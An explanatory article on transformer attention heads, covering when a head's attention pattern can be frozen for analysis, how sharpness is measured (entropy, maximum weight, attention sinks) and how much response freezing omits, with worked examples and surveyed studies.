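# Near-one-hot and diffuse attention heads: when an attention pattern can be treated as fixed

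## What does it mean to treat an attention pattern as fixed?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector of numbers, and updates those vectors layer by layer. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. At each position, a head takes a weighted average over the tokens it can attend to. The weights sum to 1 and form the head's attention pattern. A near-one-hot pattern has almost all its weight on one token, while a diffuse pattern spreads its weight over many. Researchers measure the difference with quantities such as the largest single weight or the entropy of the pattern.

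Much research on the inner workings of transformers holds attention patterns constant. A head is awkward to analyse because the network computes a new pattern for every text, from the same vectors that the head then averages. Holding the pattern constant makes the head a linear map from the tokens it reads to the token it writes to, but leaves out every effect that works by changing the attention weights. A common rule of thumb is that this omission matters little for near-one-hot heads and a lot for diffuse ones. Whether the rule is right depends partly on what the fixed pattern is meant to predict.

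### The parts of a head

Each position in the text has a vector, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only by reading from it and writing to it. A layer usually contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream.

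Write x_i for the residual-stream vector at position i. A head that writes to position i works in four steps:

1. It multiplies x_i by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query, q_i. It multiplies the vector x_j of every token it can see (in a language model, the token at position i and all earlier ones) by two more learned matrices, W_K and W_V, to get a key k_j and a value v_j.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key. These numbers are the attention scores, s_ij. Most models also divide them by a constant.
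3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total: A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik). These weights are the attention pattern at position i.
4. It averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by a last learned matrix W_O, and adds it to the residual stream at position i.

The learned matrices are the same for every text. Elhage and colleagues group them in pairs, which leaves two short formulas:

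`s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j`, where `W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K`

`output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j`, where `W_OV = W_O W_V`

The first formula describes the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the second describes the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, phrases these as the questions "where is information moving to/from?" and "what information is being moved?"

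All of the nonlinearity is on the QK side. Each score multiplies one residual-stream vector by another, and softmax then normalizes the scores, so raising one token's score takes weight from all the others. If the numbers A_ij stay constant, only the second formula remains, and it is a sum of vectors, each multiplied by a fixed matrix and a fixed number. Doubling a source vector therefore doubles its contribution, and two changes made together have the sum of their separate effects. Given its weight, each source token's contribution depends only on that token's vector.

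Elhage and colleagues extend this to a whole network with a thought experiment they call the freezing attention patterns trick. They imagine running the model once to record every head's pattern, then running it again with the recorded patterns in place of the ones the heads would compute. In the small attention-only models they studied, the logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token) in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

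### A three-token example

Suppose a head writes to the third of three tokens, and every residual-stream vector holds two numbers. The key is the first number, and the value and query are both the second. The query at the third token is 1. W_O leaves the weighted sum of values unchanged.

| Token | Vector | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 4) | 2 | 2 | 0.665 | 4 | 2.66 |
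| 2 | (1, 8) | 1 | 1 | 0.245 | 8 | 1.96 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.09 |

The head's output is 4.71. Freezing the pattern gives a map that multiplies the three values by 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and adds the results. On these inputs, it also returns 4.71.

If the second token's second number, its value, rises from 8 to 9, the frozen map predicts an output of 4.95. The real head gives the same output, because the keys do not depend on the second number. If instead the token's first number rises from 1 to 2, the frozen map predicts no change, but the real head scores the first two tokens equally, gives each a weight of 0.468, and outputs 5.68. The difference between the real output and the prediction is the pattern term, the part of the head's response that comes from the change in weights.

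The example keeps keys and values separate for clarity, but in a trained model both come from the same source vector, so a typical change to that vector changes both. With the second token at (2, 9), the output rises by 1.44, and the frozen map accounts for 0.24 of that. In preliminary results, Jermyn and colleagues found signs that the coupling goes further. They trained small interpretable substitutes for attention layers. Those that could learn what to move together with how to move it mostly did better than those that learned what to move without regard to how it was moved. So although the two circuits can be separated algebraically, a trained model may well use them together.

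### Frozen patterns and constant patterns

Fixing an attention pattern can mean either freezing it or replacing it with a constant one. A frozen pattern is the one a head had on a particular prompt, which the researcher holds constant while analysing or altering that prompt's activations (the vectors the network computes along the way). Each prompt has its own frozen pattern. A constant pattern replaces the head's own attention weights with the same pattern on every input, usually the average of the head's patterns over many texts.

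Suppose that in a second text the first two tokens have vectors (1, 4) and (2, 8), so that their weights swap and the head outputs 6.39. Averaging the two patterns gives weights of 0.455, 0.455 and 0.090, and with these weights the head outputs 5.55 on both texts. This constant pattern gives the wrong output on both texts, while a frozen pattern gives the right output on the text it came from.

Most circuit analysis uses frozen patterns. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze them to draw graphs of how a language model arrives at its next token on a given prompt. They also replace the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), nonlinear layers that process each token separately, with a more interpretable trained substitute. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also treats the attention computations as constants when it takes derivatives. Researchers usually freeze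 normalisation layers as well, holding constant the factor by which each layer rescales the residual stream. Otherwise, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains, a change in one component rescales the contributions of all the others.

Some experiments require fixed attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know how much a two-layer model gains when one head copies information that an earlier head has already copied. They recorded all the patterns, forced the model to keep them, and removed the heads' outputs in stages, so any change in the model's loss (its prediction error) had to come from what the heads copied. The gain was small in that model. If the patterns had been free to change, the loss would also have reflected how earlier heads affect where later heads attend.

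### Three claims behind "the pattern can be fixed"

In most other uses, the researcher wants to learn about the real head, whose attention weights change. Treating the pattern as fixed can then be valid in three senses, and a head may satisfy one and fail another.

The small-change claim is that the frozen map has the same derivatives as the head on the prompt where the pattern came from, so it predicts how the head responds to slight changes there. In the three-token example, the claim holds for the second token's value but fails for its key, where raising the first number from 1 to 1.1 raises the real output by 0.08 and leaves the frozen prediction unchanged. Some methods score the influence of one part of a network on another by taking derivatives with the patterns held constant. Their scores describe the unfrozen model only if the small-change claim holds.

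A researcher who swaps in activations from another prompt, or deletes a component, relies on the large-change claim, which doesn't follow from the small-change claim. If the first token's key in the example were 10 instead of 2, the head would put more than 99.9% of its weight on that token and output 4.00, and adding 0.1 to the second token's key would make no visible difference. But a swap that brought in a second token with a key of 20 would send nearly all the weight there and move the output to 8.00, while the frozen map would still give 4.00. Elhage and colleagues describe a similar problem with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. When such a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, its softmax is saturated and the derivative with respect to the key is small. An analysis based on derivatives will therefore assign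 little importance to the earlier token that made the match, even though the head depends on it to find its target.

Treating a pattern as fixed across all inputs means using one set of attention weights for the head on every text. The sharpness of the pattern on a single text is little help in judging whether a head suits this treatment. A head that always attends to the previous token could have a constant near-one-hot pattern (in terms of relative position), but an induction head could not, because its target moves with the text. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) selects heads for this treatment by how little their weights vary between inputs. This criterion favours diffuse attention, the opposite of what the rule of thumb about freezing would suggest.

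### Why an exact match proves none of them

A frozen map reproduces the head's output exactly on the original prompt because it contains the weights the head computed on that prompt. This is true whether the pattern was 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 or a third on each token, so the match doesn't test whether the pattern can be treated as fixed.

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) froze the softmax weights, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of the MLPs in several families of open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. For a given prompt, this reduced each model to one matrix per input token. Multiplying those matrices by the input vectors and adding the results reproduced the model's final output vector with a relative error of about one part in a million. Golden states that the match holds only at that input, not at nearby inputs, and that every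 input needs its own matrices. "Locally linear" therefore has a narrow meaning in the title, and the match doesn't show that the frozen model can predict the effect of even small changes to the input.

He also computed the ordinary matrix of derivatives, with nothing frozen. That matrix describes small changes, but it does not rebuild the output. Similarly, multiplying the three-token head's true derivatives by its inputs gives 4.43, while the real output is 4.71. True derivatives need not add up to the output. A frozen map gives the right output at the prompt, but its slope may be wrong.

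A report of faithful reconstruction may establish agreement only on the recorded input. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in a diffusion model with image and text streams, adds a correction term so that the frozen attention output matches the original to floating-point precision on that input. Ameisen and colleagues likewise add error terms so that their substitute model matches the original's activations and logits exactly on the prompt, but they warn that the two may still work by different mechanisms. They compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away. This comparison is a little generous to frozen attention, because a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope at that point, which frozen attention generally does not.

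Testing the small-change and large-change claims requires altering something and letting the attention weights change in response. Ameisen and colleagues altered the original model by suppressing or boosting the features (interpretable units) that their graphs marked as important, and the effects broadly agreed with the graphs. But they held the attention patterns at their unaltered values. The agreement therefore supports their account of what the heads copy, but it cannot show whether the graphs miss effects that come from changes in the patterns. They acknowledge that their graphs leave out how the patterns arise, and that for many prompts this makes the graphs "essentially useless". In one of their examples, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" without explaining why the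 heads attended there.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied that prompt again with the attention patterns free to change. They picked the heads that carried most of the information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt", roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. On the "Sally" token, they scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features only in the input to those heads' attention scores. The heads stopped performing induction, and the model predicted generic aunts' names. The values were unchanged, so the intervention would have had no effect if the patterns had been frozen. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same result. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to a token, heads in later layers start attending to it instead.

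## How sharp are real attention heads, and how is sharpness measured?

The rule of thumb sorts heads by how sharp their attention patterns are, so applying or testing it requires a measure of sharpness. Researchers use several, and the same head can look near-one-hot by one measure and fairly diffuse by another. Most published figures are also averages over many positions, heads and texts, and individual patterns can differ greatly from the average.

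### Five measures

Take one head at one position, with weights A_1 to A_n over the n tokens it can see.

- The maximum weight is the largest of these numbers. It ranges from 1/n to 1.
- The entropy is `H = −Σ_j A_j ln A_j`, in units called nats. It is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln n when every token has the same weight.
- Normalised entropy is H / ln n, which ranges from 0 to 1 at any context length.
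- The effective number of tokens is exp(H). A pattern spread evenly over k tokens has an effective number of exactly k.
- The sum of squared weights, Σ_j A_j², is 1 for a one-hot pattern and 1/n for a uniform one. Minus its logarithm is the Rényi entropy of order 2, which *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) computes for each head and token, looking for signs that a model's answer is correct.

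The table applies them to three patterns.

| Pattern | Maximum weight | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | Effective number of tokens | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 100 tokens | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.00 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 on each of two tokens, 100 visible | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on one token, 0.1 spread over 1,000 others | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.15 | 2.8 | 0.81 |

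Entropy makes the pattern with 0.9 on one token look more diffuse than it is. Its entropy is 1.02 nats, close to the 1.10 nats of a uniform pattern on three tokens and almost exactly the same as that of a pattern with weights of 0.53, 0.235 and 0.235. The large weight adds only 0.09 nats, while the thousand weights of 0.0001 on the other tokens add 0.92 between them. If the remaining 0.1 sat on one token instead, the entropy would be 0.33. Normalising the entropy doesn't help, because this pattern and the 50/50 pattern both come out at 0.15.

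A different weakness of maximum weight is that it doesn't measure how the remaining attention is spread. If a head puts 0.5 on one token, the other half could sit on a single token or be spread evenly over 1,000, and the maximum weight would be 0.5 either way. The effective number of tokens would be 2 in the first case and 63 in the second.

The sum of squared weights is close to the maximum weight for sharp patterns, because squaring makes the small weights negligible. The maximum weight is never smaller than this sum and never larger than its square root, so a sum of 0.81 puts the maximum weight between 0.81 and 0.90. An entropy of H guarantees only that the maximum weight is at least exp(−H), which is 0.90 at 0.1 nats but 0.36 at 1.02 nats. Very low entropy is therefore good evidence of a near-one-hot pattern, but a pattern with moderate entropy can still be near-one-hot.

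The most direct measure of whether an attention pattern is near-one-hot is its largest weight, m. Making the pattern one-hot on the same token moves 1 − m of the weight, which is the total variation distance between the original and one-hot patterns.

### Early surveys

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Kevin Clark and colleagues computed the average entropy of each head in BERT, a language model whose heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, attended very broadly, typically with at most 10% of their weight on any one word. They describe such a head's output as roughly a "bag-of-vectors" representation of the sentence. In the last layer, attention from the special token that BERT uses to summarise its whole input had an entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as if it were spread evenly over about 49 tokens.

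Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied the encoder of a translation model, the part that reads the source sentence. They defined a head's "confidence" as its average maximum attention weight. The most important and confident heads had consistent roles, many of which made linguistic sense. When they pruned heads from the encoder, these specialised heads were the last removed. On an English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the translation score by only 0.15 BLEU.

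*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) uses "confidence" for a different quantity, the average weight that a positional head puts on the previous token. The ordinary softmax model had three heads that specialised in the previous token, with a median confidence of 93.5%. Another head put an average of 98.5% of its weight on the question mark when the current token was an interrogative word, but that average doesn't measure how sharp the head is at other positions.

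### What averages hide

A head can be sharp at a few positions and diffuse everywhere else. Suppose it puts 0.99 of its weight on one token at 5% of positions and spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens at the rest. Its average maximum weight is about 0.06, so a survey would list it as diffuse, even if it affects the model's predictions only at the sharp positions. An average of 0.8 also doesn't show whether a head is equally sharp at every position. Its maximum weight could be 0.8 at every position, or 1.0 at three quarters of them and 0.2 at the rest.

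Some researchers therefore plot sharpness position by position. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plots each head's entropy across positions and finds that the curves differ between heads and between contexts. It distinguishes "rigid" heads, whose attention is dense and changes little, from "dynamic" ones.

Averaging across heads also causes a problem, because the result depends on whether entropy is computed before or after averaging. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), which traces how Qwen and Gemma models combine evidence from letters in a game, computes the entropy of each head's pattern before averaging. It also restricts much of its analysis to 15 heads in each Qwen model and 17 in each Gemma model, because an average over all heads would mix attention to the letters with attention that serves other functions.

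Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, instead average the attention weights of all heads in a layer and take the entropy of the average. This can make sharp heads look diffuse. If twelve heads each put all their weight on a different token, every head has an entropy of 0, but the averaged pattern is uniform over twelve tokens and has an entropy of 2.48 nats. Li and colleagues wanted to sort the tokens of a model's reasoning by how widely the layer gathers context for them, and weight them differently in training. A layer-level figure is reasonable for that purpose, but a token with high entropy by this measure may still get its context from heads that are each near-one-hot.

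Converting averages between measures also introduces errors. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) report a mean entropy of 2.013 nats and an effective number of 11.38 tokens for GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. They describe the second figure as the exponential of the first, but exp(2.013) is only about 7.5. They probably took the exponential of each entropy before averaging, which gives a larger result whenever the entropies vary. Neither figure describes a typical head, since a few very diffuse heads can raise both.

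Faumi and Sumanathilaka also found that average sharpness can conceal damage to a model. They removed the 30% of MLP neurons in GPT-2 small selected by the size of their input weights, then tested the model on sentences in which it has to name the right one of two people. After the removal, one attention head that helps copy the correct name put 0.65 of its weight on the wrong name and 0.05 on the right one, but mean entropy rose by only 0.17 nats. Sharpness measures describe only how concentrated the weights are, so a head that puts most of its weight on the wrong token can score the same as one that puts it on the right token.

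Removing attention heads had a much larger effect on mean entropy. The researchers set the removed heads' weights to zero, which made their attention scores equal and their patterns uniform. With 70% of the heads removed, mean entropy was about 3.5 nats, but that average included the removed heads, which were among the most diffuse and did nothing.

### How context length changes sharpness

The maximum entropy of an attention pattern grows with the length of the text, from 4.6 nats at 100 tokens to 11.5 at 100,000. Li and colleagues remove this growth by dividing entropy by ln n, its maximum for n tokens. But normalising this way can distort comparisons between texts of different lengths. A head that always splits its weight equally between two tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.15 at 100 tokens and 0.06 at 100,000.

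The patterns themselves can also become more diffuse as the text gets longer. Suppose one token has an attention score 9.1 higher than each of 999 others. Softmax gives it a weight of 0.90. If the text grows until there are 99,999 others with that same lower score, its weight falls to 0.08. The gap in scores hasn't changed, but the many small terms in the softmax denominator now add up to more than the large one.

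*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Petar Veličković and co-workers that attention over a whole text cannot stay sharp once the text is long enough. A finite vocabulary limits how far apart the attention scores can be, and the proof relies on this limit. The proof does not establish that a particular head is already diffuse at ordinary lengths, but it does mean that a sharpness figure measured on short texts may not hold for long ones.

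### Attention to the first token

Many heads in language models put much of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Its value vector is usually short, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream. The head still looks as sharp, by maximum weight or entropy, as one that finds and copies a particular word.

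Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold. They chose 0.3 but say there is no principled way to find the best value. Because the share of heads that pass falls as texts get longer, they compare models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens. Barbero and colleagues applied the same kind of test to the Llama 3.1 models with a stricter threshold of 0.8, averaging over 170 prompts.

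| Model | Threshold for average first-token weight | Share of heads above it | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.3 | 77% | Gu and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.3 | 92% | Gu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 0.3 | 97% | Gu and colleagues |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.3 | 99% | Gu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46% | Barbero and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 73% | Barbero and colleagues |
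| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78% | Barbero and colleagues |

The figures for the two 8B models, 99% and 46%, come from different model versions and texts, but the threshold probably explains much of the gap. Within the Llama 3.1 family, strong sinks are more common in the larger models. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much information heads mix between tokens. They also trained small models on contexts of different lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens but many at longer lengths.

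Whether a head attends to the first token also depends on the text. Gu and colleagues still found sinks in most heads when they replaced natural text with random tokens. When they repeated a single token throughout, the share of heads with sinks fell to zero in the Llama and Mistral models. In those models, every copy of the token ends up with the same vector, so the first no longer stands out.

Leaving out the special token that marks the start of a text can have a similar effect. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with this token always first in its input, and 91% of its heads had sinks. When they removed the token at test time, the share fell to 0.05% and the model's loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Researchers who omit the start token, perhaps because their software doesn't add it by default, may therefore measure much more diffuse patterns than the model normally has.

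Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how far attention to the first token overstates its influence. They calculate a token's contribution weight by multiplying its attention weight by the length of its value vector, divided by the length of the layer's output, and by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. These weights add up to 1 across a layer's heads and source tokens. In the 1B Llama model, the first token received 63% of the attention weight but 24% of the contribution weight. In the 8B model, it received 71% and 14%. Their table gives the same figures for the 3B model as for the 8B model, which may be a copying error.

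Heads that attend to a sink still have some effect on the model's output. Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token's value vector tends to point away from the other tokens' value vectors, and that shrinking it towards zero made the 8B model's predictions steadily worse. They argue that this vector cancels the small contributions that accumulate from many weakly attended tokens. Even so, a head with 95% of its weight on a sink does something very different from one with 95% on a name that it copies.

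Excluding the first token can make a head that scores as sharp score as diffuse. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token and spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over 100 others. Its entropy is 0.43 nats, which corresponds to an effective number of 1.5 tokens. Dropping the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 gives a uniform pattern over 100 tokens.

A head can also alternate between attending to a sink and doing a specific job. Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest. So the head can have a high maximum weight at most positions but move much information only at the few that follow an apostrophe.

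### Narrow tasks and general text

Researchers often choose a head because it matters on a particular task, measure its patterns on prompts from that task, and describe the head from those patterns. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that shows a head's patterns across a large body of ordinary text, with examples grouped by maximum attention weight. They used it on heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and concluded that what a head does on general text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

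One of these heads was already known to help the model track line width by attending from one newline to an earlier one. On general text, Luger and colleagues found that it also attends between the pieces of a long word and between the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that the examples hadn't revealed. Measuring its sharpness only on line breaks would omit two of its three main uses, and measuring it on recent years would make it look much less selective than measuring it on earlier ones.

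Another head was known to help answer multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct option. In general text, none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues think it does one broader job, retrieving whatever content the model has marked as relevant, but they say they aren't fully convinced.

A third case shows how much a pattern can change when one country name is replaced. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head put 0.87 of its weight at the token "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on an apparently unrelated word, "a". The researchers traced this partly to information about Zambia that an earlier head had written to that position. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" dropped to 0.08. Across 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The head may not have become diffuse, since most of its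 weight may have moved to one other token, but its weight of 0.87 on one prompt is a poor guide to its behavior on nearly identical prompts.

### How many patterns are near-one-hot?

Researchers have published very little on whether most attention patterns in current language models are near-one-hot. They have reported average entropies, maps of entropy by head, and shares of heads with sinks. None of the studies described here gives the distribution of maximum weights across the heads, positions and texts of a current model, which would answer the question directly.

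Maps of attention entropy show that sharpness varies across heads in a regular way. In *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026), two Qwen3 models that differ in size but have the same number of layers and heads have very similar maps, while LLaMA3.2-1B has a different one. The paper attributes the similarity to architecture, although models from one family may also be similar because of how their developers trained them.

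In Llama 3.1 405B, 78% of heads give the first token, the attention sink, an average weight above 0.8 on the prompts that Barbero and colleagues used. A head's maximum weight is at least as large as its weight on the first token, so at least 78% of heads have an average maximum weight above 0.8. In each of these sink heads, the first token must have a weight above 0.6 at more than half of the positions, or the average could not exceed 0.8. The averages don't show that the weight exceeds 0.9 at any position except the first, where the head can see only one token. Patterns with one dominant token are therefore common in this model, but the dominant token is usually the sink.

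Cunningham and Cirone report that the entropy of attention in the 8B Llama model, averaged over layers and heads, is 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it. If their logarithms are natural, as is usual, these correspond to effective numbers of about 3 and 14 tokens. In the 1B model the entropies are 1.40 and 2.42. Much of the apparent sharpness in these models thus comes from the first token.

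However, excluding the first token probably makes working heads look too diffuse. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, as the formula suggests, a position where the head puts 0.99 on the sink counts as much as one where it puts 0.99 on a word it copies. In the first case, the remaining 0.01 is scattered over other tokens, which raises the average even though it has almost no effect on the output.

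## How much of a head's response does freezing leave out?

The error from freezing a pattern depends on the attention weights, how much the values differ between tokens, and how the attention scores change when something earlier in the network changes. For small changes, one formula combines all three.

### The pattern term is a covariance

For one head and one position that it writes to, let p_j be the head's weight on token j, s_j the token's attention score, and v_j the token's value after multiplication by W_O. The output is `o = Σ_j p_j v_j`. Now let the scores and values change slightly.

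1. The output changes because the values change and because the weights change: `Δo ≈ Σ_j p_j Δv_j + Σ_j v_j Δp_j`. A frozen map keeps the first sum and drops the second.
2. Softmax determines how the weights change. Raising a score increases that token's exponential, but also the total that softmax divides by. The net effect is `Δp_j ≈ p_j (Δs_j − Δs̄)`, where Δs̄ is the average score change, weighted by the pattern. A token gains weight only if its score rises by more than this average.
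3. Substituting this into the second sum gives `Σ_j p_j v_j (Δs_j − Δs̄)`, which is the covariance between the values and the score changes, with each token counted according to its weight.

The full response to a small change is therefore

`Δo ≈ Σ_j p_j Δv_j + Cov_p(v, Δs)`

and the covariance is the pattern term. Because values are vectors, the covariance is a vector too. It is often enough to look at it along one direction, such as the direction that raises the logit of a particular next token.

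In the earlier three-token example, the second token has a weight of 0.245 and a value of 8, and the output is 4.71. Raising that token's key by 0.1 gives a covariance of 0.245 × (8 − 4.71) × 0.1 = 0.08, which is the response that the frozen map leaves out.

The small-change formula also has an exact version for changes of any size. It replaces Δs_j with exp(Δs_j), divides the covariance by the weighted average of exp(Δs_j), and uses the new values instead of the old ones. When the second token's key rises by 1, the small-change formula gives 0.81 and the exact one gives the true figure, 0.97.

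Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, credit *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) with the first closed formula for the derivative of a whole head. The formula has one part each for the keys, the query and the values, and freezing the attention map keeps only the values part. The 2020 paper also uses the covariance form of the softmax part of the derivative to bound the sensitivity of a modified form of attention.

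### What makes the pattern term large

If all the attended tokens have the same value, moving weight between them doesn't change the head's output. If every score changes by the same amount, the shift cancels in the softmax and the weights don't change. A large pattern term therefore requires the attended tokens to differ in both their values and their score changes. The tokens whose scores rise must also have different values, on average, from the tokens whose scores fall.

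Along any one direction, the pattern term is at most the weighted standard deviation of the values times the weighted standard deviation of the score changes. It reaches that product only when the values and score changes are perfectly correlated. A near-one-hot pattern makes both factors small. If two tokens have values +1 and −1, the standard deviation of the values is 1 with equal weights and about 0.2 with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. For the same score changes, their standard deviation also falls to about a fifth, so the largest possible pattern term is about 25 times smaller.

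If an earlier component adds the same vector to every source token, all the keys shift by the same amount, and so do all the scores. Equal score changes cancel, so the frozen map captures the whole response, provided the normalisation factors also stay fixed. The cancellation is only partial in models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so a shared vector changes each token's score differently.

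### The share of the response that freezing misses

The pattern term can be small in absolute size and still make up most of a head's response. Suppose the vector of one source token j changes by d. Its value changes by W_OV d and its score by q · W_K d, and the output changes by

`Δo ≈ p_j [ W_OV d + (v_j − o)(q · W_K d) ]`

Freezing keeps the first term in the brackets and drops the second. The weight p_j multiplies both, so the share that freezing drops depends on how far the token's value is from the head's current output, not directly on the token's weight.

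For the most attended token of a near-one-hot head, the output o is almost equal to v_j, so the second term nearly vanishes and the frozen map approximates the response well. At a maximum weight of 0.98, v_j − o is only 2% of the gap between v_j and the average value of the other tokens. For a barely attended token in the same head, v_j − o is close to the whole gap, so freezing may miss most of the head's response to that token or even get its sign wrong, although the response is small because p_j is small. Attribution scores from a frozen near-one-hot head are therefore more trustworthy for the token it attends to than for the ranking of the others.

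The part that freezing drops can also have the opposite sign to the part it keeps. In the three-token example, the first token has the most weight, but its value of 4 is below the output of 4.71. If both numbers in its vector rise by 0.1, the output of the frozen map rises by 0.067. The real output rises by only 0.022, because the extra weight on the first token comes mostly from the second, which has a larger value.

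The query affects only the scores, so freezing the pattern leaves out the head's entire response to a change in the query, whether the pattern is sharp or diffuse. This response equals the covariance between the values and the keys, multiplied by the change in the query, and it is small when the pattern is sharp.

### How large can the error be?

Suppose no score moves by more than ε, and divide the tokens into those that gain weight and those that lose it. The most weight moves if every score in the gaining group rises by ε and every other score falls by ε, which multiplies the odds between the two groups by exp(2ε). The shift is largest, at tanh(ε/2), when the gaining group's share of the weight starts below half and ends equally far above it. The total variation distance between the old and new patterns is therefore at most tanh(ε/2), which is 5% of the weight when ε is 0.1 and 46% when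 ε is 1.

The output along any direction moves by at most this share times the gap between the largest and smallest values along that direction. In the worst case, weight moves from the token with the smallest value to the token with the largest.

The same reasoning applies to any two patterns. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) replaced the patterns of six first-layer heads in GPT-2 small with approximations that separate the effects of a token's position and its content. The approximate patterns typically differed from the real ones by a total variation distance of 0.05. Gibson concludes that the error in a neuron's input is at most about 0.05 times the range of the tokens' possible contributions, and expects this to be harmless for neurons that add up contributions from many tokens.

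This bound can be very loose because the range depends on the two most extreme tokens, even if the head gives them almost no attention. But when no score moves by more than 0.1, a token with a weight of 0.0001 can't end up with more than about 0.00012. The weighted standard deviation of the values is a better guide, because each token contributes to it in proportion to its weight.

Near-one-hot patterns have a tighter limit. For small changes, a group of tokens with total weight P can gain or lose at most 2εP(1 − P), which is largest when P is one half. If one token has a weight m of at least one half, every group either includes that token and has a total of at least m, or excludes it and has at most 1 − m. No group is closer to one half than the top token on its own, so the share of weight that moves is at most

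`2ε m(1 − m)`

When ε is 0.1, this comes to 5% of the weight at m = 0.5, 4.2% at 0.7, 1.8% at 0.9 and 0.2% at 0.99. In the worst case, a head that puts 0.7 of its weight on one token is still 84% as sensitive as one that splits its weight equally between two tokens.

When every token has less than half the weight, the tokens in a diffuse pattern can nearly always be split into two groups with about half the weight each, so the limit is close to ε/2. The bounds support the part of the rule of thumb that says diffuse patterns move more than near-one-hot ones under the least favourable small change.

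Entropy is a poor substitute for m in this calculation. The two patterns described earlier have matching entropy, but the one with 0.9 on a single token can shift at most 0.18ε of its weight, while the one with weights of 0.53, 0.235 and 0.235 can shift up to 0.50ε.

### Three ways the scores can move

Not every score change produces the worst case. The table compares three patterns over tokens with values of +1 or −1, under score changes of size 0.1. Each figure is the approximate size of the resulting change in the output, given as a standard deviation in the noise column.

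| Pattern | Entropy (nats) | One score rises by 0.1 | All scores move by 0.1, up for +1 and down for −1 | Independent random noise of size 0.1 in every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens with equal weights, half +1 and half −1 | 4.61 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Two tokens with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Two tokens with weights 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

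Changing one token's key changes only that token's score. The output moves by p_j(1 − p_j) times the score change, times the gap between that token's value and the average value of the others. p_j(1 − p_j) is largest when the token has half of the attention weight. In a uniform pattern over n tokens it is roughly 1/n, so a small change to any single key barely affects a long diffuse pattern. In this column, the near-one-hot head is about twice as sensitive as the diffuse one, which is the opposite of what the rule of thumb suggests.

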